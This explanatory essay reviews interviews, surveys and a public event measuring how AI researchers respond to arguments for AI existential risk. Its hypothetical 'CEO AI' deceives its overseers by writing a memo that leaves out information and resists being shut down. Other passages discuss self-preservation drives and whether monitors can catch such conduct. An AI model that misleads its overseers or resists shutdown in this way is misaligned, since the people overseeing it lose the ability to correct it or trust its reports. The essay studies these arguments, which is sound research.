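In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers individually, presenting the alignment argument and the shutdown argument and discussing the researchers' objections. Etzioni's poll and the NLP metasurvey recorded researchers' conclusions, but not their views on the arguments for existential risk. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released that November and before AI risk became a regular subject in the news.

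Gates randomly selected 92 of the 97 researchers from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. The other five came from outside recommendations. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those emailed agreed to talk, and thought this favoured sociable people who liked discussing their work, had the time or wanted the payment. The email did not mention AI safety, so researchers who were already worried had no special reason to accept. Most interviewees were early in their careers. Their median age was about 30, and they included 38 PhD students but only three full professors, so the sample has few people like the senior researchers whom journalists were quoting in 2015.

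### The script

Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began by asking what excited and worried the researcher about AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more. Gates then spoke briefly about AGI, describing how an image-recognition network called AlexNet had set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and how ten years later OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write, translate and do a little coding and mathematics. Gates then asked whether, if money, talent and better hardware kept coming, there would ever be systems that could do every current human job, such as a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI", and if so, when.

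Gates used the CEO AI to present both arguments. For the alignment argument, Gates asked the researcher to imagine telling it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Gates pointed out that nobody knows how to turn such goals into mathematics that a system can optimise, then asked whether the researcher agreed that very capable AI systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous.

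In the shutdown argument, the CEO AI notices that some of its plans fail because people keep shutting it down. It needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out some of the information. Gates stressed that nobody had given it a drive to survive. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and whether that is dangerous.

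Both questions combine a prediction with a judgement about danger, and neither mentions extinction. A researcher who expects AI to misread its instructions in ways that hardly matter has to decide which half to answer. *Interview with cvgig* (2022), the transcript of a conversation with an anonymous computational neuroscientist, shows that someone can accept the alignment argument without being concerned about existential risk. The neuroscientist said of the argument, "Oh, I completely agree", and doubted that a society or even a single company could settle on an AI's objective. Earlier, the neuroscientist had said that if society collapsed within 50 years, climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war would be a much more likely cause than AI.

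Gates also argued back. When the neuroscientist doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI, Gates replied that DeepMind and OpenAI kept getting results Gates would not have expected, and asked what the neuroscientist made of that. Interviewees therefore heard technical arguments, evidence of AI capabilities and the opinion of a friendly, well-informed person within the same hour, so any of the three could explain a change in their beliefs.

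### How many accepted the arguments

Fifty-five researchers called the alignment argument valid, and the same number called the shutdown argument valid. These counts are generous because they include anyone who called the argument valid at any point in the conversation, even if they also called it invalid.

| | Alignment argument | Shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
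| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Most who could count as accepting it if one "invalid" were enough to exclude them | 37 (39%) | 40 (44%) |

At least 18 people must have called the alignment argument both valid and invalid, because the 55 and the 58 add up to 18 more than the number who answered. The same calculation gives at least 15 for the shutdown argument. Some may have changed their minds while talking, and others may have accepted one half of the question and rejected the other. One person other than the interviewer did most of the coding, and nobody systematically checked it. The figures are good evidence that researchers were divided, but whether a majority agreed depends on which counting rule is used.

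The case for existential risk depends on both arguments, and fewer people accepted both than accepted either one. Of the 68 academics who gave an answer on each, 44% called both valid, even under the generous rule.

Unfamiliarity explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who called the alignment argument valid, 30 had not heard of alignment before. Roughly 53% of the newcomers accepted the argument, compared with about 63% of those who knew the term. Knowing the term is only a rough measure of familiarity, since someone can know the idea by another name. Still, many researchers accepted the argument within a few minutes, although public spokesmen for the field had been dismissing it.

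The researchers also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said that it would. Of these, 32% thought it would take up to 50 years, 40% thought 50 to 200 years, and 18% thought more than 200. Some gave several answers, and 28% gave a very wide range. People who expected AGI were more likely to accept the alignment and shutdown arguments, though the correlations were modest (0.28 and 0.27, respectively).

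Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might. The analysts checked four of the nine transcripts and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that these people had moved away from "never". These shifts are the closest the interviews come to recording a change of mind, and they concern timing more than alignment or shutdown. The questioning may have encouraged them, since it is easier to pick a number than to keep refusing. When the neuroscientist said AGI was too far off to estimate, Gates asked whether that meant more like a thousand years or a hundred.

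In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for traits shared by researchers who tended to accept the arguments. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 academics, and those who accepted both had also published more highly cited work on average. This counts against the idea that the arguments appeal mainly to people on the fringes of the field. But Gates compared many pairs of variables without correcting for this, so some impressive-looking correlations would have arisen by chance. Differences between subfields were even less reliable. Computer-vision researchers seemed more sceptical than those working on safety and related topics, but Gates called that part of the data "chaotic", and most of the groups had fewer than 20 people.

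### The objections and the replies to them

The interviews are most useful as a record of why researchers rejected the arguments. Lukas Trötzmüller and Gates turned the common objections into *AI Safety Arguments*, an interactive guide with a reply to each. Field later used the transcripts to write the statements for a survey.

A common response to the alignment argument was that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. Companies have trouble selling a system that ignores its instructions. Weaker systems would also fail in smaller ways, for the same reason, well before any system could cause a catastrophe, and engineers would find the cause and fix it. Many technologies have become safer in this way.

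Whether it would work for AI depends on what kind of fix engineers make. A patch that stops the visible failure lets a company release its product while the cause remains, and a much more capable system might fail in a way that weaker systems could not. The neuroscientist complained that companies pay for small improvements over their competitors, and that most papers at the major conferences report such improvements without investigating how the networks work. This was not meant as a defence of the alignment argument, but if the complaint is right, "normal development" may not include enough of the work that the objection depends on. The objection is still a reasonable prediction about how people respond to failure, and neither side can prove its prediction in advance.

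Other interviewees said that developers would test AI systems and catch any problems before release. But tests take place while people are in control, and the worry is what a system would do if they were not. *AI safety seems hard to measure* compares this to King Lear's problem of deciding how much power to give each of his daughters when he had only seen how they behaved while he was king. It also points out that tests of today's systems may reveal little about systems with more human-like abilities. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers must align a superintelligence without being able to test their methods thoroughly in the conditions that matter.

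AI developers accept part of this. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written that it wants to know whether a model produces harmless-looking outputs "for the right reason". These replies make a passed test weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, but they do not make it likely that a system which passes will later turn on its developers. People accept some of the same uncertainty whenever they promote someone to a powerful job. But they can usually remove a bad manager, and according to the shutdown argument they might not be able to remove an AI.

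Interviewees who rejected the shutdown argument often said that people or other AI systems would be watching. The memo in Gates's script contains a reply to this, since an overseer who relies on a system's own reports can approve only what those reports describe. The same problem appeared on a small scale in the experiment where feedback taught AI systems to persuade human evaluators but didn't make their answers more accurate. Monitoring by other AI systems could help if the monitors are reliable and don't share the flaws of the system they are watching.

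The other leading objection to the shutdown argument was that nobody would design an objective that led an AI to avoid shutdown. This misses the point of the argument in its simplest form, in which the CEO AI had an ordinary objective and still tried to avoid shutdown. Developers also do not fully choose what a trained system ends up pursuing. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin, but it learned to ignore the coin and go to the coin's usual place.

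The objection is harder to answer if it means that developers could *deliberately* build systems that accept correction, for instance by giving them small tasks with deadlines or rewarding them for allowing a shutdown. The shutdown argument doesn't rule this out. The dispute is then about how hard such a system is to build and whether a competitor would sell a less cautious one, which Carlsmith treats as separate premises.

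Another of Gates's interviewees doubted that a language model had a single objective. GPT-3 had learned to imitate the writing of an enormous number of people, and the interviewee described it as having many personalities. If one of them wanted to kill all the humans, the interviewee asked, to what extent would the others "interfere with its ability to create and execute plans"? This was a fair description of GPT-3, which struggled to stay consistent for more than a few paragraphs. But that inconsistency also made GPT-3 less useful, so developers had good reason to reduce it, and an AI that runs a company has to be able to stick to a plan. The objection therefore becomes weaker as AI systems get better at long tasks.

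Several researchers pointed out that humans are misaligned too. Employees, companies and governments do not do exactly what others want from them, and civilisation copes. If AI systems are no worse, they argued, the damage they do should have a similar limit.

David Duvenaud gave the best answer in the transcripts. He told Gates that primates had produced humans, who were "very slightly smarter than them, and very slightly unaligned". Monkeys now have no say over their future, and live in zoos or jungles for as long as humans allow it. People can cope with each other's misalignment because their abilities are roughly equal and they depend on one another, but neither need be true of an advanced AI. Duvenaud also thought human misalignment was worse than the objection assumes. He said that runaway governments could already ruin civilisation permanently, and that their incompetence had saved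 people so far.

His analogy has a gap because monkeys did not train, test or monitor early humans. Humans also fit the shutdown argument imperfectly, since they do not pursue power and survival at all costs and others can sometimes persuade them to adopt different goals. A sceptic can reasonably ask why a system that learned from human writing would be more single-minded.

A related objection was that alignment need not be perfect, so the prediction in Gates's question could be true without the result being dangerous. This is plausible if people can keep adjusting the system, because they can correct a small error once they see its effects. It is less convincing if the system resists adjustment, so the strength of the objection depends on whether one accepts the shutdown argument.

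Other researchers thought AGI was impossible or too distant to discuss. The 22% who never moved from saying it would not happen usually explained that they could not see how current progress would lead there. The neuroscientist, who expected AGI in more than 50 years, accepted that AI's abilities were growing exponentially but warned that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", meaning that a curve that is about to flatten can look just like one that will keep rising. The neuroscientist expected AGI to need new kinds of hardware, agents that perceive and learn at the same time, and a much better understanding of how neural networks work.

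The point about curves is correct, but a curve that has not yet flattened also does not show where the ceiling is. Gates replied that DeepMind and OpenAI had made surprising progress without such understanding. The neuroscientist agreed that this might continue, but remained sceptical. Objections that relied on what AI systems could not do in early 2022 are weaker now, since many of those limits have gone. The claim that current methods will eventually hit some limit has not been refuted in the same way, because it included no prediction of where the limit was.

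Some interviewees disputed the importance of the arguments more than the arguments themselves. Seventeen said that people misusing AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, and eleven said that AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

Two remarks in the transcripts suggest that motives as well as arguments influenced some researchers' views. The neuroscientist said that building ever larger systems was "not the type of work that I want to be doing", and that this was "maybe biasing my response" about whether it would succeed. Duvenaud, who was already worried, said he had become "a hanger-on to the AI safety world" probably because he admired the people in it for being honest with themselves.

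### The follow-up after five to six months

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask for permission to publish their anonymised transcripts. The other 11 had agreed before their interviews. The email also asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the interview had had a lasting effect on the person's beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported a new action. So few people failed to reply that non-response can hardly have distorted these figures, although the original sample was unusual.

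People who did not accept the alignment argument reported lasting effects more often than those who did.

| View during the interview | Replied to the follow-up | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the alignment argument valid | 47 | 45% | 19% |
| Did not | 35 | 60% | 9% |
| Called the shutdown argument valid | 46 | 54% | 11% |
| Did not | 36 | 47% | 19% |

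The "did not" rows include a few people who gave no clear answer about the argument. One explanation for the 60% is that people who had not accepted the alignment argument had more to learn from hearing it. They may also have found the discussion interesting without being convinced, as the analysts suggested, or become more confident that the argument was wrong.

Chance is also a good explanation. The gap between 45% and 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so groups of this size would often differ by that much even if the interview had affected both equally. The pattern is also reversed for the shutdown argument, for both beliefs and actions. If rejecting an argument made people more open to a lasting effect, it should probably appear with both arguments. Gates concluded that people's views on the arguments and on the timing of AGI did not predict who would be affected.

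The follow-up did not ask in which direction beliefs had changed, so the 51% who answered yes could include both people who became more worried and people who decided that the whole subject was nonsense. Concern is more likely to have risen than fallen, because the interviewer was presenting the case for concern. The figure also does not measure how large the effect was. Some people probably meant only that they had learned a new argument or started to notice the subject.

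Answers to another question support this interpretation. Towards the end of some interviews, Gates asked whether the researcher had changed their mind about anything. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months later, with a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people. But of the 19 who had said no and later replied to the email, 37% also reported a lasting effect. For those who did, at least, a lasting effect seems to have meant something less than a change of mind.

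Of the 58 people who answered the question about changing their minds, 24 (41%) said yes. This percentage is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the figure for the whole group would be 25%. The 51% from the follow-up email is not affected in the same way, because Gates sent the email to sceptics and sympathisers alike.

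Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment, again mostly skipping those who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, but none of those 13 later reported a new action at work. The 12 people who did had either said no or not answered the question, and almost none had heard of alignment before the interview.

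This is weak evidence that expressing interest means little, because the numbers are small. Only 11 of the 13 answered the follow-up question. If each had had the same roughly 15% chance of reporting a new action as everyone else, there would have been about a one in six chance that none of them would. The explanations they gave at the time are more informative. Almost all said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Researchers can agree that a problem is real without having a project that fits their skills, and Gates concluded that they wanted to hear about concrete problems close to their existing work.

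A control group would have helped to show how much the interviews changed researchers' views. Gates could, for example, have interviewed a similar set of researchers about computer hardware and asked both groups for a probability of catastrophe before the interview and five months after it. In April 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up, Google announced PaLM, a much larger language model than GPT-3, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made detailed pictures from written descriptions. A researcher who became more worried that spring might have credited the interview for a change that the new systems caused. They might also have remembered the interview because the new systems made it seem relevant, in which case the interview's argument and the evidence of new capabilities both contributed to the change.

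Gates (2022) thought that the person presenting the arguments also mattered. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open one of them is to change, regardless of how persuasive the arguments are. Gates listed personal advantages such as a friendly manner, a good knowledge of AI and a position at Stanford, and suspected that an interviewer had to be something of an insider. Gates also believed that established researchers resist change more than young ones. The interview data show no clear effect of age on whether people accepted the arguments, but they can't properly test this belief because they don't measure how much anyone's views changed. The researchers who replied to the email were also answering someone they had met and mostly got on with, which may have made it more polite to say yes.

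### The reading pilot

If the relationship matters so much, written arguments should show more clearly what the arguments can do without it. Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, ran a small pilot study with 28 authors of papers from three major conferences in 2021. The participants read or watched a selection of introductions to AI safety and scored each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three scores gave this order, from most to least preferred:

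1. *More Is Different for AI* (2022), by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley
2. *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022), Gates's own talk about the interviews
3. *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* (2022), by Samuel Bowman
4. *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021), by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI
5. *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), by Stuart Russell
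6. *Current work in AI Alignment* (2019), a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano
7. *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy
8. *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2021), a talk by Carlsmith based on his report

Gates treated second and third place as roughly level, and fourth and fifth too. With 28 participants, small differences between adjacent ranks mean little, but the top and bottom of the list clearly differ. Machine-learning researchers wrote most of the favourites for others in their field. The last three were popular among effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most useful ways of doing good and has taken AI risk seriously for years. Gates and Burns also thought highly of those three. People who already accept the arguments may therefore be poor judges of which introduction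 will appeal to a sceptical colleague.

In written comments, participants repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear. They also asked for empirical evidence and for material that was "realistic" and not "speculative".

An online reader of the results objected that the study had measured how much participants liked the texts, not whether the texts persuaded anyone to take AI risk seriously. The reader noted that participants read four of Steinhardt's posts, which explain AI risk mainly in part of the last one. An article unrelated to AI risk might have ranked first. This is a serious problem for using the ranking as a guide to persuasion. People can easily agree with a text that claims little, and a participant who disliked the focus on existential risk may have been rejecting the claim itself rather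 than its presentation.

The objection does not explain the whole ranking. Gates's talk for computer scientists (Gates, 2022) spends much of its time on alignment and existential risk, and it came second. It also told participants what their own colleagues thought, which may have made it more interesting or more credible. Gates was running the study and had not yet paid the participants, so politeness could have raised the score. Gates thought this unlikely because people had been willing to criticise the talk. As another commenter suggested, it would have been more useful to ask how far each text had changed readers' minds than to ask about agreement.

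In his posts, Steinhardt offers an explanation for why researchers react so differently to these texts. He contrasts two ways of thinking about the risks of future AI, which he calls the engineering and philosophy approaches. The engineering approach starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious or seem likely to get worse, such as recommendation algorithms that promote whatever keeps people clicking. The philosophy approach starts from the limit of very advanced AI and uses thought experiments to work out what could go wrong. People who take either approach conclude that misaligned objectives are a problem, but those who take the philosophy approach are more confident that it is a big one and more inclined to think it could threaten humanity's existence.

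Steinhardt argues that most machine-learning researchers undervalue the philosophy approach and that philosophers undervalue data. He reasons that as researchers have added data and computing power, AI systems have repeatedly developed abilities that were different in kind from those of smaller systems. If that continues, extrapolating from current systems will miss some important changes, and thought experiments become a reasonable way to look for them. The participants who complained about philosophy therefore gave their highest marks to an author who defended it with evidence from their own field. That fits the idea that they objected to the style of the other texts more than to their reasoning. But Steinhardt's posts are also easier to agree with, because a reader can accept the case for thought experiments without accepting the conclusion of any particular one.

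Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reached similar conclusions in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). He had discussed the subject with colleagues during his master's degree and doctorate. Academics seemed to him increasingly open to arguments about advanced AI. He found that technical discussions interested them more than alarm did, and that they responded better when he explained the problem than when he tried to convince them. They were also already doing more safety-related work than he had realised. His account covers more people and a longer period than the pilot, but he was recalling his own conversations and had no scores to compare. Like the pilot, it is better evidence of which conversations researchers enjoy than of what they believe afterwards.

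Hobbhahn's account and the pilot do not show whether researchers preferred technical texts for their content or because of who wrote them. One commenter suspected that status explained most of the complaints, because readers call an idea insightful when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger. The commenter proposed repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, so that some participants would read Cotra's article under a well-known machine-learning researcher's name. If the article then scored higher, reputation would be part of the reason for the preference. Gates agreed that status seemed important but thought there would probably not be enough time, money or access to researchers to run the test.

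## Unfamiliarity with the arguments, tested by a survey and a public event

Gates's interviews did not establish whether sceptical researchers would worry more if they knew the arguments better. Severin Field, then a fellow at ERA:AI, an AI safety programme in Cambridge, surveyed 111 AI experts and published the results in 2025. Field concluded that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises. The survey looked for two patterns that should appear if this is right. Sceptics should know the arguments less well than concerned researchers do, and people who meet an argument for the first time should become more concerned.

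### What the experts knew

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and researchers from the ERA fellowship. The ERA researchers made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. About two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Gates had not mentioned AI safety in the invitation, but Field's consent form told people the survey would assess their familiarity with it. People tired of the subject could stop there, so the sample may overrepresent those already interested in it.

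Participants rated how well they knew four safety concepts and four machine-learning concepts on a five-step scale. The safety concepts included instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had drawn the statements from 42 of Gates's interviews, using the language model Claude to pick out the main objections.

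| | The alignment problem | Scalable oversight | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it well or a fair amount | 47% | 23% | 21% |
| Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | 33% | 58% | 63% |
| Correlation with "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.23 |
| Correlation with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
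| Correlation with "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The paper's abstract understates how familiar the experts were with instrumental convergence. It reports that only 21% had heard of the concept, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or a fair amount. 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

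People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. One machine-learning concept in the survey was empirical risk minimization, the formal name for choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data. Machine-learning researchers do this all the time, yet 43% of the experts had at most heard of the term. Similarly, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least one participant in seven must therefore have accepted something like the idea while knowing little or nothing about the term.

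### Tools and agents

Field found that the experts' opinions formed two clusters. Experts with the "controllable tool" view tend to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts with the "uncontrollable agent" view tend to expect self-preservation drives to emerge and think researchers should be concerned.

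The beliefs in each cluster support one another. A tool with no goals has no reason to resist shutdown, so anyone who thinks AI will remain a tool can reasonably expect to be able to switch it off. Etzioni had made much the same argument. One of Field's participants understood the dispute and took a side, writing that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that current language models have no objectives of their own.

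The clusters show which statements go together, but the experts themselves may not form two camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is weak enough that many experts could agree with statements from both clusters. For example, calling the risks overstated had a correlation of 0.33 with thinking AGI too far away to worry about, so each answer accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. The average answer to most of the statements was also close to the neutral midpoint.

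Participants' views also correlated with their preferences about AGI. Those who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4 out of 5, while those who wanted it never to be built gave 1.8. The second average is not very reliable, because only 7% of participants, probably about six people, wanted AGI never to be built. Beliefs about control may shape what people want, but motivated reasoning could produce the same pattern, since people eager for AGI have a reason to hope the off switch will work.

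### Does knowing the arguments cause concern?

The survey's main evidence for the unfamiliarity hypothesis is a correlation of −0.23 between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated. Squared, that means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. The other 95% comes from other sources, including the imprecision of a five-point scale. Roughly 80 people answered both questions, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.43 to −0.01. Field nevertheless describes the link as strong in the paper's conclusion.

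Agreement that researchers *should be concerned* about catastrophic risks had almost no relationship with familiarity, perhaps because the statement is too easy to accept. Some 77% agreed with it, while 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. These people may have been thinking of catastrophes unrelated to AGI, or felt that a responsible scientist ought to show some concern about any catastrophe. Either way, the 77% is not a count of researchers who accept existential risk.

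The clearest difference was over whether we can always turn AI off. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the others. One would expect a specific difference like this if arguments matter, because people who have studied how to supervise very capable systems have probably met reasons why an off switch might fail.

But people also choose what to read. A researcher who begins to worry about AI, perhaps because of a friend or a surprising new system, has more reason to look up instrumental convergence than one who thinks the worry is silly. The correlation would then exist even if the reading changed nobody's mind. Familiarity with the *alignment problem*, the most general and widely known of the safety concepts, was only weakly related to opinions about risk. Familiarity with the more specialised terms, which people learn by joining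 the safety community, was more strongly related.

The safety researchers alone may account for much of the correlation. Their published average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so seven of them seem to have rated the statements. They gave "overstated" an average of 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If these seven scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, then with a typical spread of answers the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. That is roughly three quarters of the reported figure.

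The off-switch result is fragile for the same reason. The 15% is probably three people out of about twenty. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with the statement, because their average was 1.29 and a single "agree" would have raised it to at least 1.43. If all seven were among the roughly twenty who knew scalable oversight, three of the other thirteen agreed, or 23%. Chance would often produce a gap as large as the one between 23% and 41% in groups of this size.

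Most of these safety researchers came through a single fellowship, which presumably attracted people who were already concerned and then taught them the vocabulary. It's impossible to tell from their answers whether the concern or the vocabulary came first. It would help to repeat the analysis without them, and to ask the same people about their reading and opinions twice, a year apart.

In the same survey, participants who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised way of representing how uncertain quantities depend on one another, were more likely to think AGI too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.14 with that opinion, too weak to distinguish from chance. A sceptic could use these results to argue that concern comes from ignorance of machine learning, but they may also be due to the safety researchers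 in the sample, who were less familiar with Markov random fields.

In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), around 40% of students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and those who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree. Students choose their classes, just as researchers choose their reading, so this does not show that the class made them concerned. But it weakens the claim that learning how AI works generally makes people less worried.

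Lack of exposure does not by itself lead researchers to give a probability near zero. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey notes that researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or similar disempowerment. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, those who had thought about it more gave 9%. The unfamiliarity hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but this comparison has the same problem of cause and effect.

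### Four short readings

An experiment can avoid that problem by assigning what people read. Field's participants rated the nine statements before and after reading one of the four texts, which was assigned at random and took less than five minutes to read.

The texts differed in style and subject as well as argument. The excerpt from Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* set out the alignment argument, while the excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* told a vivid story about the near future. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* concentrates on technologies other than AI. The control text, from *WIRED*, was about blocking the malicious use of AI, so it might have made some readers slightly more worried, which would hide part of the effect of the other three.

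After the readings, readers agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned. Neither change was statistically significant, and the texts produced similar results. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, but it did not measurably change their opinions more than the others did. This supports the objection to Gates and Burns's reading pilot, which was that readers can like a text without being persuaded by it.

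Field took the small shifts as a sign that the experts held robust worldviews and were perhaps defensive about them, but the experiment was too small to support that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Answers to the "overstated" statement had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on a five-point scale. With that much spread, a simple comparison of two groups' final answers has a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference only if the difference is at least about one point, the distance between "neutral" and "agree".

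Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, because it removes the differences in people's starting opinions. If people's two answers were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.8, the experiment could reliably have detected a difference of about 0.6 points. Almost any realistic effect of a five-minute reading would be smaller.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed. The results give an idea of what a large effect looks like. Belief fell by 0.57 standard deviations when the AI provided relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, and by 0.46 when people knew in advance that it would try to persuade them. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, so arguments can change firmly held beliefs.

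Half a standard deviation is about 0.6 points on Field's scale, which is about the smallest effect the experiment could detect under favourable assumptions. A fixed excerpt should have less effect than a conversation because it can't be adapted to the reader's objections. There are also more decisive facts about most conspiracy theories than about what a future AI system would do.

The experiment provides the weakest evidence about experts unfamiliar with the arguments, who matter most for testing the unfamiliarity hypothesis. About a third of the experts had at most heard of the alignment problem. If they finished the survey at the same rate as the others, only about seven of them read each text. Even if four of those seven had become noticeably more concerned, the change could easily have been too small to detect in the average for all readers.

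How researchers measure change also affects how much of it they find. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article based on an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, and 52% said they became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. But asking people whether an article has made them more concerned is a leading question. Field's participants instead rated their views twice, a few minutes apart, and showed a change only if their second rating differed from their first.

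### An hour at Harvard

People who heard the arguments from a live speaker did change their answers. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares summarised the case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

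Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven bands for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people whose two answers Kestin and Soares matched, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up one band, from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because the middle bands were 20 points wide.

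The second questionnaire also asked how much people had heard or read about the arguments before that day.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | Attendees | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

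The one remaining attendee had heard nothing about the arguments and gave a higher probability afterwards. In all, 60% of the people with a little exposure raised their estimates, as the unfamiliarity hypothesis predicts.

The result for the experts is much less certain. If each of the ten had been as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would still have been about an 8% chance that none did. Two people moving down is also weak evidence of a general decline. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, which is possible. But these "experts" were people who claimed expert-level exposure to the arguments, and they may not have built an AI system. Only eight of the 89 attendees were faculty or academic researchers in any field, while about half worked outside academia and 13 had retired.

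The question about earlier exposure came after the talk, which may have influenced the answers. People who found the talk startling might have concluded they had known little beforehand, and people who heard nothing new might have felt like experts. Either reaction would strengthen the pattern in the table. Asking the question before the talk would have prevented this.

The audience was also unusual. Harvard University announced the event by asking how a machine superintelligence could "wipe out our entire species", and people came because that interested them. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, more than double the share in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*. The unfamiliarity hypothesis is meant to explain why people dismiss the risk, but almost no one in the audience did.

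Nearly half the attendees had heard a great deal about the arguments or considered themselves experts. Concern or curiosity had evidently brought many of them back to the subject, which is the same reverse causation that complicates Field's correlations. Attendees with more exposure did not arrive with significantly higher estimates than the others. This is only weak evidence against the idea that exposure raises concern, because the event attracted people who were already worried, whatever they had read, and such a selected audience can hide a relationship that exists in the wider population.

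Chance is unlikely to explain why 29 attendees moved up and only 6 moved down. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times more likely if people tend to move up than if both directions are equally likely. But without a control group, it is hard to tell whether a sound argument, a charming speaker or a wish to please caused the shift. The organisers had told people that they would compare answers from before and after, so attendees knew the poll would measure whether Soares had changed their views.

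Attendees who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. Kestin and Soares interpret this as evidence that the attendees had really revised their beliefs, and it does suggest that they were not merely guessing. But people can also become more confident because the audience around them seems to agree, or because they have heard a persuasive case from someone who knows the subject much better than they do.

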